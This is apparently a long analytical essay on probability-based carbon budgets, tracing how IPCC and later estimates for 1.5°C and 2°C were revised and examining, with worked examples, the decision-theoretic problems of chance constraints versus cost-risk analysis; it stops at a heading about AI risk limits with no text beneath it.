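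The example is invented, but it reflects a real reliance on CO2 removal. In the same speech, Thunberg objected that the 50 percent odds depended on her generation removing hundreds of billions of tonnes of CO2 with "technologies that barely exist".

The objection has less force when policies differ only in how much CO2 they allow. A larger budget then raises the chance of exceeding 2°C by any given amount, so ranking policies by their chance of staying below 2°C also ranks them by severity. Even then, the percentage doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. With 860 gigatonnes from 2026 and the IPCC's bell curve for the TCRE, there is a 1 percent chance that warming passes about 2.4°C. With a lognormal curve fitted to the same likely range, that figure rises to between 2.6°C and 2.7°C, even though the two curves give similar budgets for a 67 percent chance.

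### The British two-part rule

One remedy is to set several limits at once, each with its own probability. In 2008 Britain's climate advisers did something close to this in the Committee on Climate Change's *Building a low-carbon economy* (2008). They looked for a path of global emissions that would keep the "central expectation" of warming by 2100 as close to 2°C as possible, and would also keep the risk of "extremely dangerous" warming very low. As an example of very low, they gave less than a 1 percent chance of 4°C. Slides for a 2011 lecture at the London School of Economics, which LSE (2011) published, call this pairing a decision rule:

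median warming ≈ 2°C, and P(warming ≥ 4°C) < 1%

The committee calculated from this rule that global greenhouse gas emissions had to fall by at least half by 2050. Dividing the remaining emissions by the expected world population gave a little over two tonnes per person, which meant that Britain had to cut its emissions by at least 80 percent from 1990 levels.

The second condition addresses severity by excluding a policy that has good odds of staying below 2°C but a 5 percent chance of reaching 4°C, which a rule about 2°C alone would allow. It also makes the comparison with vaccines and aeroplanes more reasonable, because 4°C of warming is much closer to a disaster than 1.51°C is. But a 1 percent risk is still very high compared with the risks people accept from vaccines and aeroplanes.

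The first condition, "as close as possible", set no maximum, and the committee's paths were projected to exceed 2°C. Monbiot (2008), in *Whistling in the Wind*, reports that if global emissions peaked in 2016, cuts of 4 percent a year would most likely lead to 2.1°C this century, and cuts of 3 percent a year to 2.2°C. The 63 percent chance of exceeding 2°C comes from these projections. Sandbag's *Reviewing the 4th carbon budget*, a submission to the committee, described the corresponding 37 percent chance of staying below 2°C as unusually low.

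The committee's later descriptions were vaguer. In its 2013 call for evidence for the *Review of the Fourth Carbon Budget*, it kept both halves of the rule, but asked only for "a very low chance" of exceeding 4°C, without giving a number. In *The IPCC Report and the UK 2050 target*, it wrote that its 2008 analysis had been about a "roughly 50:50 chance" of staying below 2°C, though the original odds were closer to one in three than to one in two. It didn't mention the rule's 4°C half.

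Critics also doubted that the committee's path met the 4°C condition. The committee assumed that greenhouse gases in the air could rise to the equivalent of 500 parts per million of CO2 and then fall towards 450. Monbiot argued that the higher level could trigger further emissions from soils and forests, and so prevent the fall. He cited an earlier paper by Anderson and Bows, which called for cuts of 6 to 8 percent a year between 2020 and 2040, and he concluded that the committee's path was more likely to produce 4°C than 2°C. That seems overstated, since Anderson himself now speaks of a "small but very real risk" of 4°C by the end of the century, in remarks that the National Emergency Briefing quotes. But "small" could still be well above 1 percent, and estimates of such rare outcomes depend heavily on the assumed feedbacks and the shape of the distribution.

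The choice of the second limit is also a value judgement. The committee called 4°C "extremely dangerous", while Anderson and Bows apply that phrase to anything above 2°C. If Anderson and Bows are right, a rule that permits a median of 2.2°C allows extreme danger as the most likely outcome, and keeping the chance of 4°C small does not make up for that.

The 4°C condition would add little today if the choice were only between CO2 budgets. If the 2026 method is extended to 4°C, keeping the chance of reaching that level below 1 percent would allow very roughly 1,700 to 2,300 gigatonnes, depending on the shape of the TCRE curve. An even chance of staying below 2°C allows only 1,050 gigatonnes, so any budget that met the 2°C condition would easily meet the 4°C one. The 4°C condition matters more when policies carry different kinds of risk, such as when one relies on early cuts and another on removal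 technology that may not work.

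## How new science moved the budgets

Scientists have revised the carbon budgets for 1.5°C several times since the IPCC first published them in 2014. Some revisions were larger than the difference between the budgets for a 50 percent and a 67 percent chance of staying within that limit. People who argue over which chance to use take the budget for each as given.

Budgets also shrink because people keep emitting CO2, so a fair comparison has to separate the two causes. For example, the 2014 budget for an even chance was 550 gigatonnes from the start of 2011. People emitted about 290 gigatonnes over the next seven years, which should have left 260 at the start of 2018. The IPCC's new estimate for that date was 580, so scientists had revised the budget upwards by 320. The table repeats this subtraction for each later estimate, in gigatonnes of CO2 and with rounded emissions:

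| Estimate | Counted from the start of | 50% chance | 66–67% chance | CO2 emitted since the previous start date | Revision at 50% | Revision at 66–67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC synthesis report, 2014 | 2011 | 550 | 400 | | | |
| IPCC special report on 1.5°C, 2018 | 2018 | 580 | 420 | 290 | +320 | +310 |
| IPCC report on the physical science, 2021 | 2020 | 500 | 400 | 80 | 0 | +60 |
| Lamboll and colleagues, 2023 | 2023 | 250 | 60 | 120 | −130 | −220 |
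| Earth System Science Data, 2026 | 2026 | 130 | 80 | 130 | +10 | +150 |

The large swings at the bottom of the last column arise mostly because the estimates include different uncertainties. The 2023 budget of 60 gigatonnes allows for uncertainty in the zero emissions commitment, which lowers it by about 100 gigatonnes, while the 2021 and 2026 budgets leave this out. Someone who looked only at the 66–67 percent budgets would think the budget had grown between 2023 and 2026, although people emitted another 130 gigatonnes in those years.

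### Why the budget grew after 2014

The IPCC based its 2014 budgets on simulations from large climate models. It took the total CO2 emitted since the nineteenth century by the time simulated warming reached 1.5°C, and subtracted what people had actually emitted by 2011. This method works only if the simulated past matches the real one.

Suppose a model simulates 1.10°C of warming by 2011, but measured warming is 0.95°C. The model then has 0.40°C left before the 1.5°C limit, while the real world has 0.55°C. The method subtracts the model's past error of 0.15°C from the warming that remains, which removes about 330 gigatonnes from the budget at the median TCRE.

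The newer method starts from measured warming and estimates only the warming still to come. According to Rogelj, this is why the 2021 budget for an even chance was about 300 gigatonnes larger than the 2014 one, after adjusting for emissions. An average error of about 0.14°C is enough to explain a change of that size.

Richard Millar and nine colleagues, including Rogelj, Forster and Allen, had argued for a larger budget in Nature Geoscience in September 2017. They put human-caused warming in 2015 at about 0.9°C, which left 0.6°C before the 1.5°C limit. In two thirds of the model simulations they examined, people could emit about 730 gigatonnes of CO2 after 2015 before warming rose by that much. The IPCC's 2014 budget for a 66 percent chance of staying within the limit would have had only about 200 gigatonnes left after 2015.

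Some newspapers took the paper as proof that climate models had exaggerated global warming, a reading Millar and Allen publicly rejected. Other climate scientists objected to the starting point of 0.9°C because it came from a temperature record that had few measurements in the Arctic, the fastest-warming region, and used water rather than air temperatures over the oceans. In 2018 Andrew Schurer and colleagues argued in the same journal that the budget depends heavily on the choice of temperature record and pre-industrial baseline. At the median TCRE, every extra 0.1°C of past warming removes about 220 gigatonnes from the budget, so critics could accept the new method and still reject much of the increase.

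The IPCC's 2018 report partly supported both sides. It started from measured warming, as Millar's team had, but used an estimate of 0.97°C for 2006–2015. Rogelj explains that this figure already corrected for gaps in the measurements and for differences between temperature measures. The report's budget for a 66 percent chance was 420 gigatonnes from 2018. By then, the 2014 budget would have had about 110 gigatonnes left and Millar's about 650, so the IPCC kept a little more than half of the proposed increase.

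How to measure temperature remained an open question. The 2018 report also gave budgets based on the other kind of temperature record, which were 770 gigatonnes for a 50 percent chance and 570 for a 66 percent chance. Switching records added 150 to 190 gigatonnes to the budgets, about as much as accepting a 50 percent chance instead of a 66 percent chance.

### A better-known TCRE

Between 2018 and 2021 the IPCC reassessed every term in the budget formula. Adjusted for emissions, the budget for an even chance hardly changed, but the budget for a two-in-three chance rose by about 60 gigatonnes.

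Most of that rise came from a narrower range for the TCRE. The range was 0.8°C to 2.5°C per 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon in 2018, and 1.0°C to 2.3°C in 2021. The middle of the range stayed the same, so the 50 percent budget did too. But the 67th percentile moved closer to the middle, which made the 67 percent budget larger. Rogelj estimates that this added about 50 gigatonnes of CO2 to the 67 percent budget for 1.5°C and 100 for 2°C.

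The 50 percent budget stayed stable because several changes cancelled out. The IPCC updated its estimates for dozens of gases, climate sensitivity and the carbon cycle, and together the updates left the expected non-CO2 warming unchanged, which Rogelj calls "pure luck".

The changes he lists do not quite add up to the net change, though. The lower estimate of past warming added about 65 gigatonnes to the 50 percent budget, and the new adjustment for feedbacks subtracted about 11. Together they should have raised the budget by more than 50 gigatonnes, but the net change was close to zero. Revised records of past emissions may explain part of the difference.

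### Why the budget has fallen since 2021

The carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C fell by 370 gigatonnes between the IPCC's 2021 report and the 2026 update. According to Earth System Science Data, people emitted about 250 of those gigatonnes between 2020 and 2025. New estimates of aerosols removed about 100 more, and a newer set of emission scenarios removed about 10. A higher estimate of past warming, made after several unexpectedly hot years, removed the last few tens of gigatonnes.

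To estimate non-CO2 warming, the IPCC had used MAGICC, a simple climate model that researchers calibrate with records of past emissions. After researchers corrected the record of aerosol emissions and recalibrated the model, it projected about 0.05°C more warming from the loss of aerosols as countries burn less fossil fuel. This reduced the remaining carbon budget by about 100 gigatonnes of CO2.

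The IPCC's working group on mitigation already had the new version of MAGICC for its 2022 report. The group wrote that the update would reduce the 1.5°C budget by about a fifth, but it did not publish a new table, so the IPCC's official figure remained the 500 gigatonnes published in 2021 in an earlier part of the same assessment.

Lamboll and colleagues broke the change up to January 2023 into steps. The table combines their four changes of method, which include fitting a curve instead of a straight line to the scenarios and measuring non-CO2 warming at the temperature peak:

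| Change to the 50% budget (Gt of CO2) | 1.5°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC budget from 2020, before rounding | 494 | 1,347 |
| CO2 emitted since | −117 | −117 |
| New version of MAGICC | −112 | −134 |
| Adding a second simple climate model, FaIR | +59 | −43 |
| Newer emission scenarios | −10 | +97 |
| Changes of method | −68 | +69 |
| New budget | 247 | 1,220 |

Apart from emissions, these steps removed about 130 gigatonnes from the 1.5°C budget and only about 10 from the 2°C budget. The individual revisions at 2°C were just as large, but they mostly cancelled each other out. At 1.5°C, about half of the net revision came from the researchers' choices of method, and the rest from new models and data.

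The table also helps explain why the 2023 and 2026 estimates agree so well once three years of emissions are subtracted. Forster and colleagues use the IPCC's 2021 method for their main budgets and combine MAGICC and FaIR only in a supplementary calculation. Their main budgets therefore leave out both the 59 gigatonnes that FaIR added and the 68 gigatonnes that the changes of method removed. These two amounts nearly cancel, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

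### Do the revisions discredit the percentages?

In 2021 the 50 and 67 percent budgets for 1.5°C differed by 100 gigatonnes. Scientific revisions have moved the budgets by larger amounts, about 300 gigatonnes after 2014 and about 120 between 2021 and 2026. Suppose governments had adopted the 67 percent budget of 400 gigatonnes in 2021. By 2026 people had emitted 250 gigatonnes, which left 150. But the 2026 budget for a 50 percent chance is only 130, so emitting the remaining 150 would give about a 45 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, even though total emissions would stay within the budget adopted in 2021.

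The percentages cover uncertainty in the TCRE, whose median stayed the same throughout these revisions. The large changes came from past warming, non-CO2 warming and the use of climate models, and the percentages leave out the first two. Choosing between 50 and 67 percent may make less difference than the next correction, but that would make the percentages false precision only if they covered everything scientists were unsure about.

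The IPCC had also warned in 2021 that the climate's response to non-CO2 emissions could move the budget by at least 220 gigatonnes either way. The later aerosol revision moved it by less than half that amount. The warning was in the table, but readers who looked only at the columns of percentages would have missed it.

Another check on the percentages is whether each new central estimate fell within the older range. Counted from 2020, the 2026 budget for an even chance is about 380 gigatonnes, between the 300 and 900 that the IPCC gave in 2021 for 83 and 17 percent chances. Counted from 2011, the 2021 budget for an even chance is about 870, slightly above the 850 that the IPCC gave in 2014 for a 33 percent chance. Neither result should have greatly surprised a user of the earlier table. This is weak evidence, because there are only two cases and the new estimates may be wrong too.

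The 2014 percentages deserve more criticism than the later ones. Their main fault was a bias that scientists could have found by comparing the simulations with measured temperatures. The 2021 percentages were sound for the uncertainty they covered, but they left out too much to protect a policy against new findings.

Including more factors in the estimate would have given more protection against later revisions. The 2023 estimate also includes the zero emissions commitment and feedbacks, and moving from a 50 to a 66 percent chance lowers its budget by 190 gigatonnes. A margin of that size would have absorbed the whole revision between 2021 and 2026, but it would have made the budget much smaller from the start. Revisions can also raise the budget. Governments that had followed the 2014 budgets would have cut emissions faster than later science required for the same stated chance.

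### Two budgets for the same date

Even estimates for the same date can differ. The Global Carbon Project is an international research network that publishes a yearly account of CO2 emissions. Its 1.5°C budget from January 2026, in the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025), is 170 gigatonnes, while Forster and colleagues give 130 for an even chance from the same date. The two teams are much closer at higher limits:

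| Temperature limit | Global Carbon Project (Gt) | Earth System Science Data, 50% chance (Gt) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 170 | 130 |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 500 |
| 2.0°C | 1,055 | 1,050 |

In earlier years, the Global Carbon Project averaged the IPCC's 2021 budget with the latest yearly update by Forster's team, after subtracting the CO2 emitted since each starting date. The same calculation reproduces the 170 gigatonnes. The IPCC's 500 gigatonnes from 2020, minus 250 emitted, leave 250. The update available in late 2025 gave 130 gigatonnes from the start of that year, and subtracting 42 for 2025 leaves 88. The average is:

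(250 + 88) / 2 = 169

The project's figure is higher mainly because it averages a newer estimate with the IPCC's 2021 estimate, which does not include the aerosol revision. Averaging is reasonable if both estimates contain useful independent information. Here the newer estimate is mostly a correction of the older one, so the average keeps half of an error that scientists have already identified.

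In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) put the remaining budget at 150 gigatonnes. The averaging method gives about the same budget from the start of 2027 for a 50% chance. People were on course to emit 43.3 gigatonnes in 2026, but the project's figure fell by only 20 gigatonnes because the average now included the higher update from June. If Forster's team subtracted only the year's emissions, their budget from 2027 would be under 90 gigatonnes.

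In the 2026 table, 170 gigatonnes corresponds to about a 40 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C. A government that adopts the same amount as the other team's "50 percent" budget therefore has a chance about ten percentage points lower than it intended, according to the 2026 table. A rule that sets a required confidence level does little to determine the budget unless it also specifies whose estimate to use.

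### How the yearly updates work

Forster's team started the Indicators of Global Climate Change (IGCC) series in 2023 to fill the gap between IPCC reports, which appear six to eight years apart. The 2026 edition is the fourth. The team draws on more than 40 global data sets and publishes each edition in a journal along with the data. Governments do not approve the results line by line, as they do with an IPCC summary.

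The most important rule is to stay close to the method the IPCC assessed in 2021. The team adopts new data and limited improvements but does not consider fundamentally different approaches. It also lists the main reasons for any change from the IPCC's figures and puts alternative calculations in a supplement.

The team also recalculates old estimates of past warming with current methods. The IPCC's 2018 report put human-caused warming in 2017 at 1.0°C, while the current method gives 1.12°C. Because both figures are for the same year, the difference must come from rounding, data or method rather than new warming. For 2010–2019, the recalculation gives 1.07°C, the same figure the IPCC reported in 2021. The rise to 1.24°C for 2016–2025 is therefore a real increase rather than a change in the method.

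This procedure lets outsiders trace each change, but it can delay improvements. In its yearly tables, the team still measures non-CO2 warming at net zero rather than at the temperature peak. The tables' percentages still cover only uncertainty in the TCRE, although the team also calculates versions that cover more. The next IPCC assessment, which the team expects in about two years, is the natural time to change the standard.

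Even with a fixed method, one year's correction can offset a year of emissions in the budget estimate. The 2025 edition gave a remaining budget of 130 gigatonnes from the beginning of 2025, according to *Global carbon emissions on track to exhaust 1.5°C budget in three years*. The 2026 edition gives 130 gigatonnes from the beginning of 2026, although people emitted about 42 gigatonnes in between. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) says this is because estimated human-caused warming rose less than scientists had expected. At the median TCRE, 42 gigatonnes corresponds to only 0.02°C of warming, so a correction of that size was enough to offset the year's emissions.

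Without the correction, the budget would have fallen to about 90 gigatonnes, so a reader who sees 130 twice might wrongly think that a year of emissions had not reduced it. The next correction may lower the budget. Frequent publication makes such noise visible, but it can also tempt governments to treat an upward correction as a reason to wait.

The updates also depend on continued measurements. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, warns that NASA climate satellites face proposed termination, that weather balloon networks are shrinking and that important ocean monitoring relies on short-term project funding. If those measurements stop, scientists will find it harder to tell whether a budget needs correcting.

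### The UN's response to a nearly spent budget

By 2026 the remaining budget for 1.5°C was so small that United Nations bodies stopped presenting plans to stay within it. In September the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published *Limiting Overshoot*, which describes a path of "overshoot, peak, and decline" as the best remaining option. Warming would pass 1.5°C, peak as low as possible and then fall as people removed CO2 from the air.

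Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that UNEP found one path that would stay within the carbon budget, in which CO2 emissions fell steadily from 2025 and reached zero by 2031. A straight-line decline from 42 gigatonnes a year over six years would emit about 126 gigatonnes, close to the 130-gigatonne budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5C. Emissions had not begun such a decline when the report appeared.

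UNEP went further on 21 October in its yearly *Emissions Gap Report*, which compares countries' pledges with the paths that would meet the Paris goals. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that UNEP said the chance to keep to "no or limited" overshoot, meaning no more than 0.1°C above 1.5°C, had been lost, and called a larger exceedance "imminent and unavoidable".

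UNEP's conclusion that exceeding 1.5°C is "unavoidable" depends on a judgement about how fast societies can cut emissions, as well as on the carbon budget. The 2026 table still has 130 gigatonnes for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C and 30 for an 83 percent chance, so on those figures an immediate end to emissions would probably keep warming below that limit. UNEP's judgement is well founded, because total CO2 emissions were still rising.

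UNEP kept the same percentages but applied them to different outcomes. Its new "lowest possible" overshoot scenario has a 66 percent chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. The scenario omits the earlier aim of keeping any excess over 1.5°C within 0.1°C, and closely resembles the IPCC's category for a return to 1.5°C after a high overshoot.

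The scenario would require removing about 320 gigatonnes of CO2 from the air this century and storing it permanently. A rough check with the 2026 budgets gives a similar amount. A 67 percent chance of staying below 1.7°C allows 390 gigatonnes of further emissions, and the same chance for 1.8°C allows 550. Returning to 1.5°C with an even chance means bringing net further emissions back down to 130 gigatonnes, so people would have to remove between 260 and 420 gigatonnes. UNEP says removal on this scale would be technically and economically challenging and may not be achievable.

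Others drew different lessons from the same findings. In UNRIC's *Climate* (2026), the UN's information service for Western Europe called the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable" in its headline, although UNEP still treats a return to 1.5°C as the goal for 2100. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) criticised the September report for saying little about phasing out fossil fuels.

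The new scenario also changes how far behind countries appear to be. UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the 2035 gap between countries' pledges and the new scenario at 16 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases, in CO2 equivalent. Against the 1.5°C scenario from the previous year's report, the gap would have been 25 gigatonnes. Changing the scenario therefore reduced the gap by more than a third without any country pledging to emit less.

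## How such a rule behaves when knowledge improves

Governments that adopt a carbon budget know that scientists will probably revise it, as they have several times already. Such revisions cause problems for a rule that requires a limit to hold with a fixed probability. New knowledge can make the rule impossible to satisfy, and learning more can look harmful when judged by the rule. Researchers who study mathematical methods of decision-making have argued about these problems since the 1970s.

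### The formal rule

A chance constraint normally belongs to a larger problem, in which someone wants to keep a cost as low as possible. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) sets out the problem in essentially this form:

minimise cost(x), subject to P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x is the decision and ξ is whatever the decision-maker does not know. The function f gives the amount by which the outcome exceeds the limit, so the limit holds when f is zero or less. The tolerated chance of failure is ε.

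A carbon budget for a 67 percent chance fits this form. The decision is how much more CO2 to emit, the unknown is the TCRE, f is the peak warming minus the temperature limit, and 1 − ε is 0.67. Cutting emissions costs money, so the cheapest choice that satisfies the constraint is to emit the largest amount of CO2 it allows, which is the published budget.

Banks use an equivalent rule when they cap their "value at risk", the loss they have a stated chance of not exceeding. The 2026 budget of 80 gigatonnes for 1.5°C puts the 67th percentile of peak warming at 1.50°C. The rule ignores how far warming exceeds 1.5°C in the remaining third of cases, which is the severity objection again.

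The P in the formula depends on the evidence, so better measurements of the TCRE will change it. The formula does not specify whether the 67 percent refers to today's evidence or to later evidence. This makes no difference if people learn nothing more, but the two readings lead to very different plans if they expect to learn.

### Three possible climates

Suppose the climate is one of three equally likely kinds. The most CO2 people can emit without exceeding the temperature limit is 600 gigatonnes in the first, 300 in the second and 100 in the third. The rule requires a two-thirds chance of staying within the limit. Without any cuts, people would emit 600 gigatonnes. The cost of a cut is the square of its size in hundreds of gigatonnes, so a cut of 300 gigatonnes costs 9 and a cut of 500 costs 25.

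The table compares three cases. In the first, nobody learns which climate is the real one. In the other two, scientists find out before anyone has emitted anything, and these two cases differ in how governments then apply the rule.

| | No learning | Learning, rule reapplied afterwards | Learning, rule applied only in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions if the climate allows 600 Gt | 300 (cost 9) | 600 (cost 0) | 600 (cost 0) |
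| Emissions if the climate allows 300 Gt | 300 (cost 9) | 300 (cost 9) | 300 (cost 9) |
| Emissions if the climate allows 100 Gt | 300 (cost 9) | 100 (cost 25) | 600 (cost 0) |
| Average cost | 9 | 11.3 | 3 |
| Chance of staying within the limit | 67% | 100% | 67% |

Without learning, people emit 300 gigatonnes, which is safe in two climates out of three. If they learn the true climate and apply the rule again, the average cost rises from 9 to 11.3. Economists measure the value of information by how much it lowers the expected cost, so its value here is 9 − 11.3, or −2.3. A government that wanted to satisfy the rule as cheaply as possible would therefore refuse the information even if it were free.

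The cost rises because learning makes the rule stricter. Before people know which of the three climates they face, the rule allows a plan to fail in one of them. Once they know, each plan's chance of success is either 0 or 100 percent, so only a plan certain to succeed meets the two-thirds requirement. People save 9 in the best climate but pay 16 more in the worst. They now always stay within the limit, but the calculation includes only the cost of that extra safety, not its benefit.

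This suggests a reply that Held (2020), in *Cost Risk Analysis*, attributes to an anonymous reviewer. Perhaps nobody should ask what information is worth under a fixed target, because the calculation leaves out the benefits of meeting the target. That is a good answer to the minus 2.3. But governments have to decide how much to spend on satellites and ocean measurements, and a rule that cannot put a sensible value on the results is of little help to them.

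The last column shows another way out, in which governments could read the two-thirds as applying only in advance, averaged over everything they might learn. Information then has a positive value of 6, because they can save the effort in the climate where staying within the limit takes the most effort. But when scientists announce the worst climate, people make no cuts and emit six times the safe amount. They would justify this by saying that they would have stayed within the limit if the climate had been different. Hardly anyone would accept this after hearing the bad news, so the plan is not credible either.

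### An old dispute

Charnes and Cooper introduced the method in 1959. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gave an example in which information had a negative value, and perfect information was even worse than partial information from a sample. Information normally can't do harm, because a decision-maker can ignore it, and perfect information is normally worth at least as much as a sample.

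Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, describing the dilemma as something Blau "believes" rather than as an established result. Others sided with Blau. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that its users took the necessary care. It compared the method with one that, unlike a chance constraint, includes the cost of correcting a decision later. After a further exchange, Nau used a numerical example in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)* to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within such a rule.

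A chance constraint allows success in some situations to offset failure in others. Suppose a rule selects the cheapest plan with at most a 33 percent chance of failure. A cheap plan has a 30 percent chance of failing and an expensive plan has a 10 percent chance, so the rule selects the cheap one. Now add an independent 20 percent chance that something outside anyone's control breaks the limit under either plan. The cheap plan's chance of failing rises to 44 percent and the expensive plan's to 28 percent, so the rule now selects the expensive one, even though the added risk is the same for both.

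This violates the principle that decision theorists call "independence". People who violate it can end up worse off by learning more if they correctly foresee their later decisions and consider only what can still happen.

Held writes that Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2011 that information could have a negative value in the climate problem too. It is less clear how often it would. The result in the three-climate example depends on the numbers used. If the cost rose in proportion to the cut instead of to its square, learning would lower the average cost from 3 to 2.7. If the worst climate allowed 200 gigatonnes instead of 100, learning would lower it from 9 to 8.3. Information looks harmful only when the deepest cuts are much more expensive than moderate ones.

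Having only three possible climates also exaggerates the effect of small pieces of news. If new evidence raised the probability of the worst climate from 33.3 to 34 percent, emitting 300 gigatonnes would no longer satisfy the rule. People would have to limit emissions to 100 gigatonnes, and the cost would rise from 9 to 25. The TCRE can take any value in a range, so similar news would change a real carbon budget only slightly.

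The example also assumes complete knowledge, but incomplete knowledge can cause the same problem. Suppose scientists can find out only whether the climate is the best of the three. If it is not, the other two are equally likely, and 300 gigatonnes has just an even chance of being safe. The rule then requires a budget of 100 gigatonnes. The average cost is 16.7, which is higher than with complete knowledge.

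### When no plan satisfies the rule

Held considers it more serious that learning can make a probabilistic target impossible to meet. Suppose that, in the example, the worst climate allows no further emissions, but people will emit at least 100 gigatonnes whatever they do because replacing power stations and vehicles takes time. Before scientists know which climate is real, emitting 300 gigatonnes satisfies the rule. If they then discover that the worst climate is the real one, every plan fails when the rule is reapplied, so the rule can't be used to choose between them.

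CO2 makes this problem worse because it accumulates. In the original example, the worst climate allowed 100 gigatonnes. If people have already emitted 200 when scientists find that the worst climate is the real one, the only way back under the limit is to remove CO2 from the air. To be sure of satisfying the rule after any possible discovery, people would have to emit no more than 100 gigatonnes before scientists know which climate is real. They would be planning for the worst climate from the start, although the rule requires only a two-thirds chance.

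Better knowledge could already show that no emission cut can keep warming below 1.5°C. On the rough calculation that includes the zero emissions commitment, even an immediate end to net CO2 emissions would give only about a 62 percent chance of staying below that limit. If scientists soon learned the true values of the commitment and the TCRE, there would therefore be about a 38 percent chance of finding that no cut would be enough. For 2°C, the chance would be only a few in a thousand.

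This difficulty arises whenever the best available plan is not certain to succeed and people may later learn that it will fail. It does not depend on how anyone values information, so the reviewer's reply does not remove it.

### Charging for excess warming

The remedy that Schmidt and colleagues proposed is cost-risk analysis. It replaces the hard limit with a charge for exceeding it, which the decision-maker weighs against the cost of cutting emissions. Leaving out the adjustment for time, Held's formula is:

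maximise the expected value of U − β × R(T)

U is economic welfare, which falls as people spend more on cutting emissions. R(T) is the penalty for temperature T, which is zero up to the temperature limit and rises above it. The weight β sets how much welfare people would give up to avoid warming above the limit. Every plan now has a score, so there is always a best one, and information cannot have a negative expected value.

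In the three-climate example, suppose people count each 100 gigatonnes above the safe amount as a loss of 12. Without learning, the best plan is still to emit 300 gigatonnes. This costs 9 and has a one-in-three chance of a 200-gigatonne excess, which adds an expected loss of 8, for a total of 17. With learning, people emit 600, 300 or 100 gigatonnes, as under the reapplied rule, at an average cost of 11.3 and with no excess. Knowledge is now worth 5.7 instead of minus 2.3 because the calculation includes the danger that people avoid.

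The penalty for exceeding the budget has to grow with the size of the excess. Suppose any breach counts as a flat loss of 30, and the worst climate again allows no emissions. Without learning, people would still choose to emit 300 gigatonnes. But if they discovered they were in the worst climate, they would lose the 30 whatever they did, because even the minimum emissions of 100 gigatonnes would be a breach. They would then do best to stop cutting and emit 600. With a penalty of 12 per 100 gigatonnes of excess, they would emit the minimum.

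Neubersch and colleagues ruled out this kind of surrender in 2014 with their Axiom of Sacrifice Inhibition. Under the axiom, people who have emitted too much to reach the best outcome should aim for the nearest outcome still available, not a worse one. A penalty that rises linearly above the limit satisfies the axiom, and Held calls this the most conservative choice.

### What cost-risk analysis gives up

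Under cost-risk analysis, no temperature is strictly off limits. If the loss per 100 gigatonnes of excess is 9 instead of 12, people who discover the worst climate will emit 150 gigatonnes, 50 more than is safe, because the last part of the cut costs more than the loss it prevents. A court or a voter can easily check whether a plan satisfies a 67 percent rule, but it is harder to hold a government to a limit it may exceed whenever staying below is too expensive.

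Someone also has to choose β, and few people know how much they would pay to avoid a tenth of a degree of excess warming. Neubersch and colleagues proposed deriving β from the target that governments had already announced. They read the "likely" chance of staying below 2°C as 66 percent and chose β so that the best plan without learning would just achieve it. Nobody has to name a price, but β then depends on a probability that governments never properly agreed on. That probability may not determine a single value of β either. In the three-climate example, any charge between 9 and 18 leads people to emit 300 gigatonnes when they cannot learn, but the best plan after learning depends on which charge was chosen.

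The economist Martin Weitzman argued that if the probability of extreme warming falls slowly enough as temperatures rise, the expected damage can be infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis then leads to the greatest possible emissions cuts. Held finds that cost-risk analysis can run into a similar problem when the charge rises steeply. He suggests either keeping the straight-line charge or capping the extra charge per degree above some very high temperature. Both options solve the mathematical problem, but they also limit the weight given to the worst outcomes.

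Cost-risk analysis applies no charge below the limit, so it ignores the harm that warming does before it reaches 2°C. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes how Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz tried to fill this gap by adding estimates of damage to agriculture, labour productivity and health, while keeping a charge for the damage that nobody can yet quantify. The estimated damage accounted for 58 percent of the risk represented by a 2°C limit with a 65 percent chance of success, and the rest still depends on a precautionary judgement.

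Avakumović and Blanz also found that, with an updated climate model, cost-risk analysis and the cheapest way of meeting a fixed target lead to nearly the same outcomes. Held argues that a fixed target is a good approximation in many cases, so the roughly 1,000 target-based scenarios that the IPCC assessed in 2014 remain useful. A fixed probability may therefore be good enough for a government choosing its next investments. The two methods differ more on how to respond to a large surprise and how much to spend on learning more.

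### Reassessment and failure

A government can keep a fixed probability for its clarity, but the rule must then state when officials will reassess the budget and what they must do if no plan meets it. Without a reassessment date, it is unclear whether the 67 percent refers to the original evidence or the latest.

The interval between reassessments matters because emissions continue in the meantime. At about 42 gigatonnes a year, they would use up the 100-gigatonne budget for the worst-case climate in less than two and a half years. A reassessment that waited for the next IPCC report, six to eight years after the last, would come too late, but a yearly update could still be in time.

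The rule should also state whether favourable findings can increase the budget. If reassessment could only reduce it, people in the three-climate example would emit 300 gigatonnes even after learning that 600 was safe, and the average cost would be 14.3. Accepting that cost may be reasonable because it stops governments from using every favourable revision as an excuse to emit more, but they should know the cost when they choose the rule.

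If no plan reaches the required probability, governments can fall back on the plan with the highest chance of success, but only while some plan still has a chance. In the worst-case climate, where no emissions are left in the budget, every plan fails. A rapid cut is still the best choice under a rule to keep the excess as small as possible. The United Nations Environment Programme's "lowest possible" overshoot scenario of 2026 follows this rule, but it came only when the 1.5°C budget was nearly used up. If governments had agreed on such a fallback in 2015, they would have known in advance what they would have to do if they missed the budget.

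## What AI risk limits now say about confidence

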